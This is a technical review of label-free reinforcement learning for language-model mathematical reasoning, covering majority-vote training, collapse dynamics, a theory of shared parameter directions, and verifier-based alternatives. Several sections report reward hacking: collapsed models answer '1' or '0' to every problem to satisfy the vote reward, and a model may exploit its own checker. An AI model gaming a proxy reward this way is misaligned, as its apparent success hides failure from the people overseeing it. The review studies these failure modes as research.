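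Two of the three exceptions were problems that improved. The greedy answer to each was wrong at first, but the sampled solution with the highest reward was usually correct. On the third problem, which got worse, the highest-reward solution alternated between right and wrong. The outcome depended on whether the reward favored correct solutions to that particular problem, which it can do even when the greedy answer is wrong.

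In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues tested whether the effects carry over to other problems. They picked six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, trained a model on each one separately, and tested it on the two problems that had improved before. The greedy answers to both test problems went from wrong to right, even though training reinforced errors on the training problem.

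This shows that training on wrong answers can help on other problems, but the test favored that result. Both test problems were already known to need only a small change in the model, because its most confident solutions to them were usually correct. Testing the problem on which the model had gone from right to wrong would have shown whether the same training also does harm.

### Why small datasets stayed stable

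He et al. found evidence that sharpening does not directly cause the collapse. If it did, training repeatedly on a few problems should produce collapse fastest, but they found the opposite. They took subsets of DAPO-17k with between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained on each subset for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training therefore used each problem in the smallest set 600 times and most problems in the largest set only once.

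Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds. When the model trained on 32 problems, its answers to each problem quickly became almost unanimous, but its accuracy on those problems stayed high compared with the other runs.

This result is convincing because every run used the same number of steps. In another comparison, He and colleagues trained for one pass on datasets of about 8,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 56,000 problems and saw a clear decline only on the two largest. A pass over 56,000 problems takes seven times as many steps as a pass over 8,000, so longer training, rather than more data, could explain that decline.

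A similar contrast appeared when the model trained on its own test problems. Accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024 rose and leveled off when the model trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, but rose and then fell when it trained on DAPO-17k with the same batch size. He and colleagues conclude that label-free training is safe at test time, when the dataset is small.

They propose that a small dataset leads the model to memorize isolated answers without changing much else. As evidence, they measured how far the model's output distribution moved from the original. After 600 steps, the divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. That difference seems small, given that one model still worked and the other was ruined. They also measured each divergence on that run's own training problems.

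The stability may arise partly because training effectively stops. Once all eight solutions to a problem agree, GRPO gives that problem no weight, and with 32 problems this soon happens to nearly all of them. With thousands of problems, each batch contains new disagreements, so the updates continue. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives another explanation, in which collapse comes from a direction of change that all the problems share.

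I don't think small datasets are safe in general. Gao and colleagues trained a model to lower its token entropy on one problem, and average accuracy peaked around step 10 and then fell. Their method acts on every token, so it keeps changing the model even when the final answers agree. When Lin and colleagues trained on majority votes for the 500 problems in MATH-500, a Llama model lost accuracy on more than half of them even though its average accuracy rose.

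### When almost every vote is wrong

He and colleagues extended the small-dataset result by choosing problems on which the votes were wrong. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem in DAPO-17k and looked for problems where the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained on 32 of these.

In the first steps, one or two of the 32 votes were right by chance, since training used only eight solutions per vote. After step 100, all the votes were wrong. The model's solutions came to agree almost completely on wrong answers, yet its accuracy still improved slightly, by less than one problem on AIME 2024 and about two on AMC 2023. Accuracy stayed between about 4% and 6% on AIME and between about 33% and 38% on AMC.

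This resembles the image experiment by Press and colleagues, in which a classifier improved when trained only on images it had initially misclassified. In both cases, the training examples had wrong pseudo-labels, yet accuracy rose on other examples. These results count against the idea that label-free training works by reinforcing answers that are already right. The gain must come from something the examples share, and it carries over to other examples because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

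However, there are good reasons not to treat the two as the same effect. The noisy images all had the same obvious fault, as did the test images. Adaptation could also correct wrong labels as it moved images of the same class closer together. The language model's votes on its training problems stayed wrong to the end, so any improvement elsewhere happened without the model getting those problems right.

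The image experiment also had a better control, because Press et al. trained on all the images as well. Most of the benefit remained when the correctly classified images were left out. He et al. don't report what share of the ordinary gain remains when the votes are wrong.

It is also unclear what the mathematics problems have in common. For images, the effect can fail when a distribution shift merges the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins, because entropy minimization then reinforces the wrong grouping (*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, 2026). Nobody has identified a similar structure for mathematics problems. A base model may only have learned to finish its solutions and put the answer in a box, which any reward that favors readable answers could teach. Sorting the test solutions by format, or repeating the run with random rewards, would help to show whether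 the improvement comes from these habits or from better reasoning.

### Using collapse to measure a starting model

He et al. use collapse to gauge how much a model would gain from training with true answers. They train the model on majority votes until reward accuracy falls below 1% and call the number of steps this takes the model collapse step. The idea is that a model whose confidence is a better guide to correctness will both take longer to collapse and gain more from training with true answers.

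They tested this on seven models. The table compares the collapse step with the gain on AIME 2024 from training for one pass over DAPO-17k with true answers. The last column shows a common alternative that needs no training, which is the share of AIME problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts minus its single-sample accuracy.

| Starting model | Collapse step | Gain with true answers (points) | Gain from 256 attempts (points) |
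|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

The models fall in almost the same order by collapse step as by true-answer gains, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for repeated attempts. The order also holds among the five Qwen models, so it isn't just a difference between families. Still, with seven models and a test of 30 problems, the advantage over repeated attempts depends on a few pairs of models whose order could easily have been different.

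He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no true answers. The training doesn't need them, but computing reward accuracy does. The majority-vote reward can't replace reward accuracy, since it also approaches 1 in stable runs on small datasets. Counting how often a model gives the same answer to unrelated problems could be a substitute. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering 0 to every problem.

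The 1% threshold also shows how far these runs depart from the theorem. When a vote is right, all the rewards for that problem are right, so reward accuracy below 1% means that fewer than 1% of votes are right. If a model's votes were right on a quarter of the problems at the start, the theorem implies that reward accuracy would end at 25%. For it to fall below 1%, the majority vote has to become wrong on nearly all the problems where it was right.

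In vision, Press and colleagues used a closely similar method to estimate a classifier's accuracy by counting how many predictions change during adaptation. Both methods use label-free training to test the starting model rather than to improve it. The vision method needs labels only to fit its curve on other datasets, so it comes closer to being label-free on the data of interest.

The step at which a model collapses also depends on the training settings. To save computation, He and colleagues made 64 small updates per step, and the models collapsed earlier, at steps 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195. If this list follows the order of the table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed at step 19 instead of 160, about as early as the Llama and OLMo models. In a separate set of runs, math-specialized Qwen models were more stable than the general base model, the reverse of their order in the table.

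### Qwen, Llama and the stage of training

He and colleagues also compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written solutions. Reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model, stayed above 80% throughout its run of about 260 steps. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

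Fine-tuning helped in both families, and the Qwen models lasted longer than the Llama models both before and after it. But the Llama models had about five times as many parameters, and the two fine-tuned versions had learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. Instruction tuning gave less consistent results. The instruction-tuned Llama outlasted the other Llama models, while the instruction-tuned Qwen reached complete agreement by step 180, like its base model.

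In these runs, the base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner, so high entropy at the start doesn't protect a model. This also bears on the idea that collapse results from losing variety in a model's reasoning.

Model size doesn't have a clear effect either. He et al. report that smaller models were more stable. In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4B version, and a 3B model derived from Llama outlasted its 8B counterpart. In the table above, however, Qwen3-8B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and Qwen2.5-7B lasted longer than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

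### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable. They also say that the starting model, not engineering choices, determines when it happens, which is too strong. Depending on the settings, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached the collapse threshold after 172, 280 or about 1,000 steps. This range is far wider than the 160 to 383 steps across the five Qwen models in the table, which were all trained with the same settings.

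The evidence that decline is inevitable is strongest for large datasets. He and colleagues describe long majority-vote runs on thousands of problems, and all of them ended in decline, whatever the settings. Zhang, Cheng and Chu's label-free runs also all collapsed eventually, with different models and several rewards. A model trained this way for thousands of steps without checking against true answers will probably get worse.

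Among the runs that did not collapse, those with self-certainty and with the distilled Qwen model are weak evidence of stability because they lasted only about one pass, and the most stable majority-vote run took four passes to fail. The other runs, on 32 problems, are better evidence. They lasted 600 steps and did not collapse with any of the three seeds. They also reached nearly complete agreement, which left little to drive further change.

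Convergence on the initial majority answers is different from collapse, so the theorem doesn't establish that collapse is inevitable. A model that converged this way would be certain and often wrong, but usually more accurate on average than when it started. It is reasonable to call collapse "inevitable" in long runs on large datasets, but He and colleagues have not shown that it follows from rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. They also tested a reward that made the model check its own arithmetic, and it held up much better.

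## Why a model can end up giving every problem the same answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on majority votes until it gave the same answer to every problem. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, works like TTRL but mostly uses large training sets instead of the test problems. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.

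They trained on three sets of problems and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. Training on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems worked about as well as training with true answers. When they trained on DAPO, the harder set of about 17,000 problems that He and colleagues also used, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell.

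As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward suddenly rose. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with a few unrelated tokens. When it was asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote the word "espionage" and put 1 in the answer box. In the similar case that Rahman and colleagues found, the model still reasoned correctly before answering 0. A majority vote counts only final answers, so once the final answer stops depending on the reasoning, the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning coherent.

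### Stopping early, fixed labels and easier problems

Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so Shafayat and colleagues could choose a good stopping point using true answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170.

They also tried taking all the votes from the original model before training and keeping them fixed. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. Under fixed labels, answering 1 to everything earns a reward only on the few problems whose label is 1. Training on fixed labels can still fail in other ways, and He and colleagues ruined a model with 1,024 updates toward fixed votes.

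Shafayat and colleagues' third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by the original model's accuracy or by the size of its majorities, which requires no labels. With both methods, accuracy held up through three passes and reached about the level achieved by training on the whole set with true answers. Three passes over a third of the problems take as many steps as one pass over all of them, so the model had time to collapse. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on these problems. The researchers note that longer training might still cause collapse.

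### What sharpening one problem at a time can't explain

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model earns the maximum reward if it gives the same response to every prompt. It would earn just as much if it answered each problem the same way every time but gave different problems different answers, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the model ended up giving every problem the same answer.

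The theory of sharpening described earlier, a version of which Zhang, Yao and colleagues also present, implies that training should settle on each problem's leading answer. If that answer is 12 on one problem and 45 on another, training should end with 12 and 45. To end with 1 on both, it would have to replace the leading answer on each problem.

The timing also suggests that the failure does not develop separately on each problem. With 16 problems per step, a pass over DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps. When accuracy peaked, the model had seen about half the problems once and the rest not at all, so whatever caused the later fall in accuracy must have spread from one problem to another.

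Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, measured how training on one question affects the answers to others. They used majority votes to train language models on ten-option multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In sets of 64 questions trained together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% without sharing between questions. Before training, they had measured how strongly an update on each question would move the others, and they used these measurements to simulate the runs. The simulated changes in how often each letter won had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. The results show that joint training changes which answers win, but the models were far from giving every question the same answer, and most questions kept their initial leader.

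### The push from a majority vote

Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a theory of how such interactions could lead a model to give every problem the same answer. The theory starts with one problem that has two possible answers, A and B. As before, p is the probability of A, and the logit z is positive when A is more likely than B.

Suppose a model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, and we draw three samples and reward those in the majority. A sample of A earns the reward unless the other two are both B, so its chance of reward is 1 − (1 − p)². For a sample of B, the chance is 1 − p². Subtracting the second from the first gives 2p − 1.

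A rewarded A raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p and occurs with probability p. A rewarded B lowers it in proportion to p and occurs with probability 1 − p. Both cases contribute a factor of p(1 − p), so the average push on the logit is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is for the simplest reinforcement learning rule. For three samples, GRPO's push is the same formula multiplied by √2.

Entropy minimization, as derived earlier, pushes the logit z by z p(1 − p). The two formulas differ only in that this one has the factor z where the other has 2p − 1, and 2p − 1 is close to z/2 near a tie.

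| Logit z | Probability of A | Majority-vote push | Entropy push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.058 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.091 | 0.197 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.095 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

Majority-vote training and entropy minimization both push the model toward whichever answer is ahead, and both pushes weaken as the model becomes certain. The majority-vote push is strongest when the leading answer has a probability of 0.79, and the entropy push is strongest at 0.82. The pushes also differ in overall size, but this matters little because it is equivalent to using a different learning rate. On a single question, a language model trained on votes therefore behaves almost like an image classifier trained with Tent.

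### Adding a parameter that all problems share

Now take N problems and give each a logit made of two parts:

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coupling λ sets how strongly v moves each logit.

Each training step averages the pushes from a batch of problems. The parameter u_i changes only when problem i is in the batch, so on average it gets a 1/N share of the signal. Every problem in every batch contributes to v. With a learning rate of η, the average change in a logit per step is

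(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (the average of F over all problems).

The coupling is squared because it affects both how strongly the problems move v and how strongly v moves the problems. With 1,000 problems and λ = 0.1, the two coefficients are 0.001η and 0.01η, so the shared term would be ten times as large as the other if all the pushes were the same.

Suppose half the problems start with a logit of 0.5 and half with −0.5. Their pushes on v cancel, so v doesn't change. But sampling noise will eventually move v a little, say by enough to raise every logit by 0.1. The logits are then 0.6 and −0.4, and the pushes are 0.067 and −0.047. The average push is about 0.01 in the direction of the shift, so the shift grows.

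When the model is more confident about the problems, the shift shrinks instead. If the logits are 2 and −2, the same shift gives pushes of 0.076 and −0.084, which average −0.004. The effect reverses at a logit of about 1.32, where F peaks, so a common bias grows only while the model is largely undecided about the problems.

### The critical number of problems

The model ends up giving every problem the same answer if the shared bias dominates before the model becomes confident in its answers to individual problems. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the signal, so the model takes longer to become confident in each answer. The bias grows at the same rate however many problems there are, so a larger dataset gives it more time to grow.

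To find how much it grows, Ding divides the growth rate of the bias by the rate at which the problems sharpen. This cancels the learning rate and leaves λ²N F′/F, where F′ is the slope of F. Integrating from the initial logit a to the peak gives the logarithm of the total growth:

Λ = λ²NG, where G = log(F at its peak / F at a).

For an initial logit of 0.5, G is log(0.0962/0.0576), or about 0.51. In simulations, collapse set in when Λ was about 2.6, which means that the bias had grown about 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

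N = 2.6/(λ²G),

or about 506 when λ = 0.1 and 126 when λ = 0.2. Simulations at these two couplings gave critical numbers of 536 and about 100.

These couplings are illustrative, and nobody has measured the corresponding value in a large language model. The theory explains why there should be a threshold, but not why it should be near 500. The critical number of 506 fits the experiment by He and colleagues, in which runs on 128 problems were stable and runs on 512 collapsed, but that fit depends on the chosen coupling. A coupling of 0.05 would have given a critical number of about 2,000.

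This explanation is also less useful for understanding a single pass through a large dataset. When the model has seen each problem at most once, its answers to a problem have not had time to sharpen from training on that problem alone, and how much the bias grows depends on the number of steps rather than on N. The decline on DAPO began during this first pass.

### Simulations of the theory

In Ding's simulations, the initial majority answer was right on 80% of problems, and the correct answer was A for half the problems and B for the other half. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the answers to all the problems converged to the same one, so accuracy fell to 50%, even as the reward approached 1. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings could end either way, depending on sampling noise early in training.

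Starting confidence strongly affected collapse. Raising the initial logit from 0.15 to 1.1 increased the critical number of problems from 189 to 8,740, and above 1.32 no answers changed, even in much longer runs. When 30% of the problems were uncertain and the rest confident, collapse still occurred, but only with about 14,700 problems. These results fit Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training on problems with large initial majorities delays collapse.

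Drawing 16 samples per problem instead of three raised the critical number from about 550 to about 1,560. But in experiments by He and colleagues on about 17,000 problems, drawing more samples made collapse come sooner. These results don't strictly conflict, because the critical number determines whether a model collapses, not how quickly. Still, using the theory to justify drawing more samples would go against the evidence from real language models.

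A second kind of coupling protects against collapse. If sharpening the model's answers to one problem also makes it more confident in its existing answers to others, all the problems leave the undecided range sooner. When this effect was strong enough in the simulations, no dataset size Ding tried led to collapse.

### A small Transformer with and without a shared direction

Ding also tested the theory on real but tiny neural networks. Given six digits, the networks had to decide whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, they were right 82% to 92% of the time. Ding then trained them on majority votes.

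The ordinary network often collapsed to giving every problem the same answer, and it did so more often when trained on more problems. In one setup, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the same network less confident, also increased collapse.

A modified network computed one output for the original digits and another for the digits with their two halves swapped, then subtracted the second from the first. Anything that raises the output equally for all inputs cancels out, so the network has almost no shared direction. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Swapping the halves also reverses the correct answer, so the design builds in part of the solution, which could have explained why no run collapsed. But when Ding kept the design and added a strong shared bias to its output, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. At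 least in this network, collapse onto one answer required a shared direction.

Predicting collapse was harder. Ding measured the initial network's kernel, which describes how strongly an update on one input changes the output on another. The resulting predictions ranked runs well by risk, but the average predicted probability of collapse was too low, at 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. For one network with an estimated G of zero, the theory implied almost no growth of the bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that the kernel changes during training. In one case, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass.

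Ding then added a bonus for varied answers, based on the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch. Without it, seven of eight runs gave nearly every problem the same answer. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 did, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network answered A and B about equally often and with high confidence, in a pattern unrelated to the sums. The bonus had blocked the most unstable shared direction, which allowed another to dominate.

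### Evidence from language models

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, which Ding did not test. They trained three Qwen and Llama models on 7,500 MATH problems using majority votes. As accuracy collapsed, each batch contained fewer different final answers, until whole batches shared one. The model's probabilities changed much faster on the tokens of the final answer than on the reasoning before it.

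They then kept the vote-based reward but blocked its effect on the answer tokens, so it could change only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. With this mask, training stayed stable for ten passes, and removing the mask brought the collapse back. The model also avoided collapse when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, but it collapsed quickly when they received three quarters.

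The mask does not correct wrong votes, so wrong votes alone can't explain the collapse. A shared direction is a plausible explanation, because every solution opens its answer box with the same tokens, and a parameter change that makes "1" more likely after them affects every problem at once. Ye and colleagues did not identify which parameters changed, so their experiment supports this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

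Wilson and colleagues measured gradients and found that the errors from wrong votes had almost no common direction across problems. This doesn't rule out a bias that grows from sampling noise, which would be hard to detect early on, and the measurements did show a trace of one. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for updates from true answers, so they accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. Nine steps are too few to tell whether this small common component would have grown into a collapse.

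### Image classifiers and diversity terms

Image classifiers can collapse in much the same way. In *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, Mummadi and colleagues explain that training a network for confidence can make it predict one or a few classes for every image. When they ran Tent on images with reduced contrast, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 5.4% to 27.5% after one pass but fell to 1.3% after five. Tent also did worse when it adapted on more images. They attribute this partly to the extra updates, whereas He and colleagues found that dataset size mattered even when the number of steps was held constant.

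The theory should also apply to entropy minimization, since it depends only on the shape of the push. For an initial logit of 0.5, the entropy push gives a G of 0.64, close to the 0.51 for majority votes. The scaling and shift parameters that Tent changes affect every image, so there are plenty of shared directions.

The usual remedy in vision is a diversity term, which SHOT also uses. Let q(c) be the average probability the network gives to class c across many images. With C classes, the term

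Σ q(c) log(C q(c))

is zero when the network predicts all classes equally often overall and reaches log C when it always predicts the same one. Minimizing it together with the entropy of each prediction favors a network that is confident about each image but gives different answers to different images. A batch of 64 images can't represent 1,000 classes, so Mummadi and colleagues keep a running average, made up of 90% of the old value and 10% of the new batch.

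They added this term to Tent and also froze the network's last layers. After five passes, accuracy was 24.1% on low-contrast images instead of 1.3%, and 34.0% on images with Gaussian noise instead of 16.0%. Low-contrast accuracy had been 35.6% after the first pass, so it still fell, but less than it did without the changes. It is unclear from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the diversity term and how much from freezing the layers.

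Ding's bonus for varied answers is essentially the same remedy, but it didn't preserve accuracy, possibly because a trained classifier already places images of the same class close together, so balancing the classes tends to preserve roughly correct groupings. In Ding's small network, other groupings were easier to reach than the correct one.

Mathematics problems pose a further difficulty because they have no fixed list of answers that should all be equally common. A simpler rule could penalize a model for giving the same answer to many unrelated problems. That would have discouraged the model in Shafayat and colleagues' run from repeatedly answering 1, but a model could satisfy the rule by giving each problem a different wrong answer.

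## Training signals that can correct a confident error

If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, sharpening on that question makes the error worse. Resets, filtering, diversity terms, small datasets and early stopping can limit the damage, but none of them indicates which answer is right. Correcting the error directly requires a signal that scores right solutions above wrong ones even when the wrong ones are more common. Several signals can do this, and they differ in how much information they add beyond the model's current answers.

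### Agreement across rewordings

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to remove mistakes that depend on how a question is worded by using two versions of each problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the problem with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. The model in training writes eight solutions to each version, and the majority answer to each version serves as the pseudo-label for the other.

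Suppose a problem asks for the overall change in a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The right answer is a 4% fall, but the model answers "no change" in five of eight solutions. When the problem is rewritten to be about a town's population, the model makes this mistake in only two of eight solutions. After the swap, the original problem gets the right label, but the rewritten one gets the wrong label. The disagreement shows that one version has an error, but not which one. The two updates pull in opposite directions, so the method slows sharpening here more than it corrects the mistake.

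If six of the eight population solutions also give "no change", both labels are wrong and the swap rewards the misconception twice. More samples would not help, for the reason Wang, Wang and colleagues gave for ordinary voting. Rewording can therefore expose only errors that depend on the wording.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the problem alone and changes the source of the votes. A second copy of the model, the teacher, supplies the pseudo-labels. After each step, its parameters become

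α × (old teacher) + (1 − α) × (current model),

with α rising from 0.99 to almost 1. On this schedule, the original model still makes up a little under a quarter of the teacher after 300 steps. The labels therefore change more slowly than in ordinary voting, but they aren't fixed. The table shows results after training on about 14,000 problems from DAPO.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC |
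|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 20.9 | 39.2 | 10.5 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 49.4 | 25.9 |
| Majority votes | 78.6 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| Rewording | 78.4 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 20.9 |
| Slow teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 19.7 |
| Both | 81.6 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 21.8 |

The slow teacher was more dependable than rewording. It stayed stable through about three passes over the data, while ordinary voting collapsed. Rewording was stable on the easier MATH problems but also collapsed on DAPO. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewritten DAPO problems differed less from the originals than the MATH ones did. A simpler explanation is that the current model still supplies both labels, so it can earn the full reward by answering 0 to both versions of a problem.

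Updating the teacher also mattered. Llama scored 49.8% on MATH-500 with an updated teacher and 45.0% with a frozen one. On Qwen3-4B-Base, label accuracy stayed at about 25% with a frozen teacher but rose steadily with an updated one. However, a slowly updated teacher only delays the feedback from the model's own mistakes. If the model keeps making an error for long enough, the teacher will start making it too.

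Swapping labels adds little beyond the benefit of the extra data. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.2% on MATH-500 when trained on both versions of the MATH problems with ordinary votes, and 81.2% with swapped labels. The swap depends on a capable rewriter. With Qwen3-8B as the rewriter, the score was 79.2%, slightly below the 79.8% from ordinary votes on the original problems alone. Qwen3-1.7B produced usable rewrites of only 27% of the problems.

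Rewording and using the teacher each roughly double the number of solutions to generate. Like ordinary voting, both need final answers that a program can compare.

### Agreement across separate models

Voting across separately trained models should remove errors that only one of them makes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

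*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Chance explains some of the agreement, and the vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. Even so, someone without an answer key would not have known which model to trust.

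### Checking that is easier than solving

A model may be able to recognize a right answer that it seldom produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap. A model writes many solutions and then judges each one, for example by scoring it from 1 to 10. The gap is

(accuracy of the solutions it accepts) − (accuracy of all its solutions).

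Let c be the share of solutions that are right, and suppose the model accepts a fraction a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted solutions is then

ca / (ca + (1 − c)b),

which is higher than c whenever a is greater than b. The right answer doesn't have to be the most common one. Take question 2 from the earlier example, where the right answer had a probability of 0.3 and the leading wrong answer 0.4. If the model accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, accuracy rises to 53%.

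This fails if the model also finds the leading wrong answer convincing, as happens when the same misconception affects both solving and checking. If the model accepts that answer 80% of the time too, the wrong answer's share grows from 40% to 49%, while the right answer's share reaches only 37%.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models released in 2024 or earlier, so their figures are weak evidence of what current models can check. The differences between tasks are more likely to still hold. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 solved only 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, but filtering its solutions added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version had no gap, even though checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits.

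On GSM8K, training on the accepted solutions reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size tested. The models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, which suggests that they were settling on wrong answers to some questions. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from checking, which is why two of the models improved by more than the gap.

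### The Countdown experiment

He et al. used self-checking as a reward for reinforcement learning. In a Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 4, 6 and 25 can make 126 as (25 − 4) × 6. Checking an expression takes one line of arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others.

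The paper is ambiguous about where the reward came from, and the meaning of the result depends on it. The paper states in one sentence that an exact scoring function computed the rewards. But its appendix contains prompts for the model to return "True" or "False" for each expression, and it calls the resulting score the proxy reward used in training. This score's agreement with the true reward also dropped at around step 200 before settling above 50%, whereas an exact scoring function would have agreed every time. The reward was therefore almost certainly the model's own verdict, with the exact function used to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model.

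On both models, self-checking led to higher accuracy than a confidence reward based on the average log probability per token. He and colleagues don't claim that it matched training with exact rewards. If a checker accepts everything, its reward accuracy equals the model's accuracy and rises as the model improves. The recovery in reward accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped exploiting the checker, although they interpret it that way. The steady rise in the share of puzzles solved is better evidence that the verdicts were useful.

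Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts. Both listed four conditions to verify, but the successful one also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, rising from just over 60% to more than 80%. Someone without labels would have had trouble predicting which prompt would work.

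He and colleagues group self-checking with compilers and proof checkers as external rewards. They favor external rewards because a compiler doesn't get worse as the model changes, but a model's own verdicts can. The experiment therefore shows that checking can be a better guide than confidence on a task with simple, explicit rules, but not that a model can safely judge its own work for as long as training continues.

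Self-checking costs one more generation per solution. It can catch slips in arithmetic and broken rules, but it offers little on questions of fact.

### Running programs and checking proofs

An exact checker removes the model's judgment from the reward. Suppose a model writes eight programs to identify leap years, and all eight count every fourth year as a leap year. A majority vote would give them all full marks, but a test that expects 1900 not to be a leap year would fail them all. This works however confident the model is, provided the tests include such a case. If the model writes the tests itself under the same misconception, the faulty programs will pass.

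One way to correct a confident error is to let code execution define the right answer. For example, if a model writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, running it on 3, 4 and 10 gives 14, so the correct output is known without a person supplying it. According to He and colleagues, Absolute Zero (2025) trains a model on similar programming tasks, using execution for the reference solutions and tests for the only reward, without human-labeled problems or human-written solutions.

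Some mathematical problems allow similar checks. He and colleagues also describe LADDER, a method that trains on integration problems. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a program can check a proposed formula by comparing numerical values at sampled points.

Formal proofs cover much more of mathematics. In a proof language such as Lean, a program checks every step, and the reward is usually 1 for a completed proof and 0 otherwise, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). AlphaProof and an extension of Kimina-Prover use this reward to train on a single problem at test time, much as TTRL does with votes. The DeepSeek-Prover models also train on those of their own proofs that pass a checker, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Early self-training on majority answers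 used the same process but selected outputs by agreement.

A proof checker can't detect that a formal statement differs from the problem someone meant to pose, so a correct proof of the wrong theorem earns the full reward. Using a proof checker therefore includes the work of translating problems into formal language, which isn't possible for most questions in law, medicine or history.

Exact checkers are also less useful on problems the model almost never solves, because they can reject a wrong answer but can't supply the right one. If one solution in a hundred is correct, eight attempts include a correct one only 8% of the time, and 64 attempts 47% of the time. GRPO makes no update when every attempt fails.

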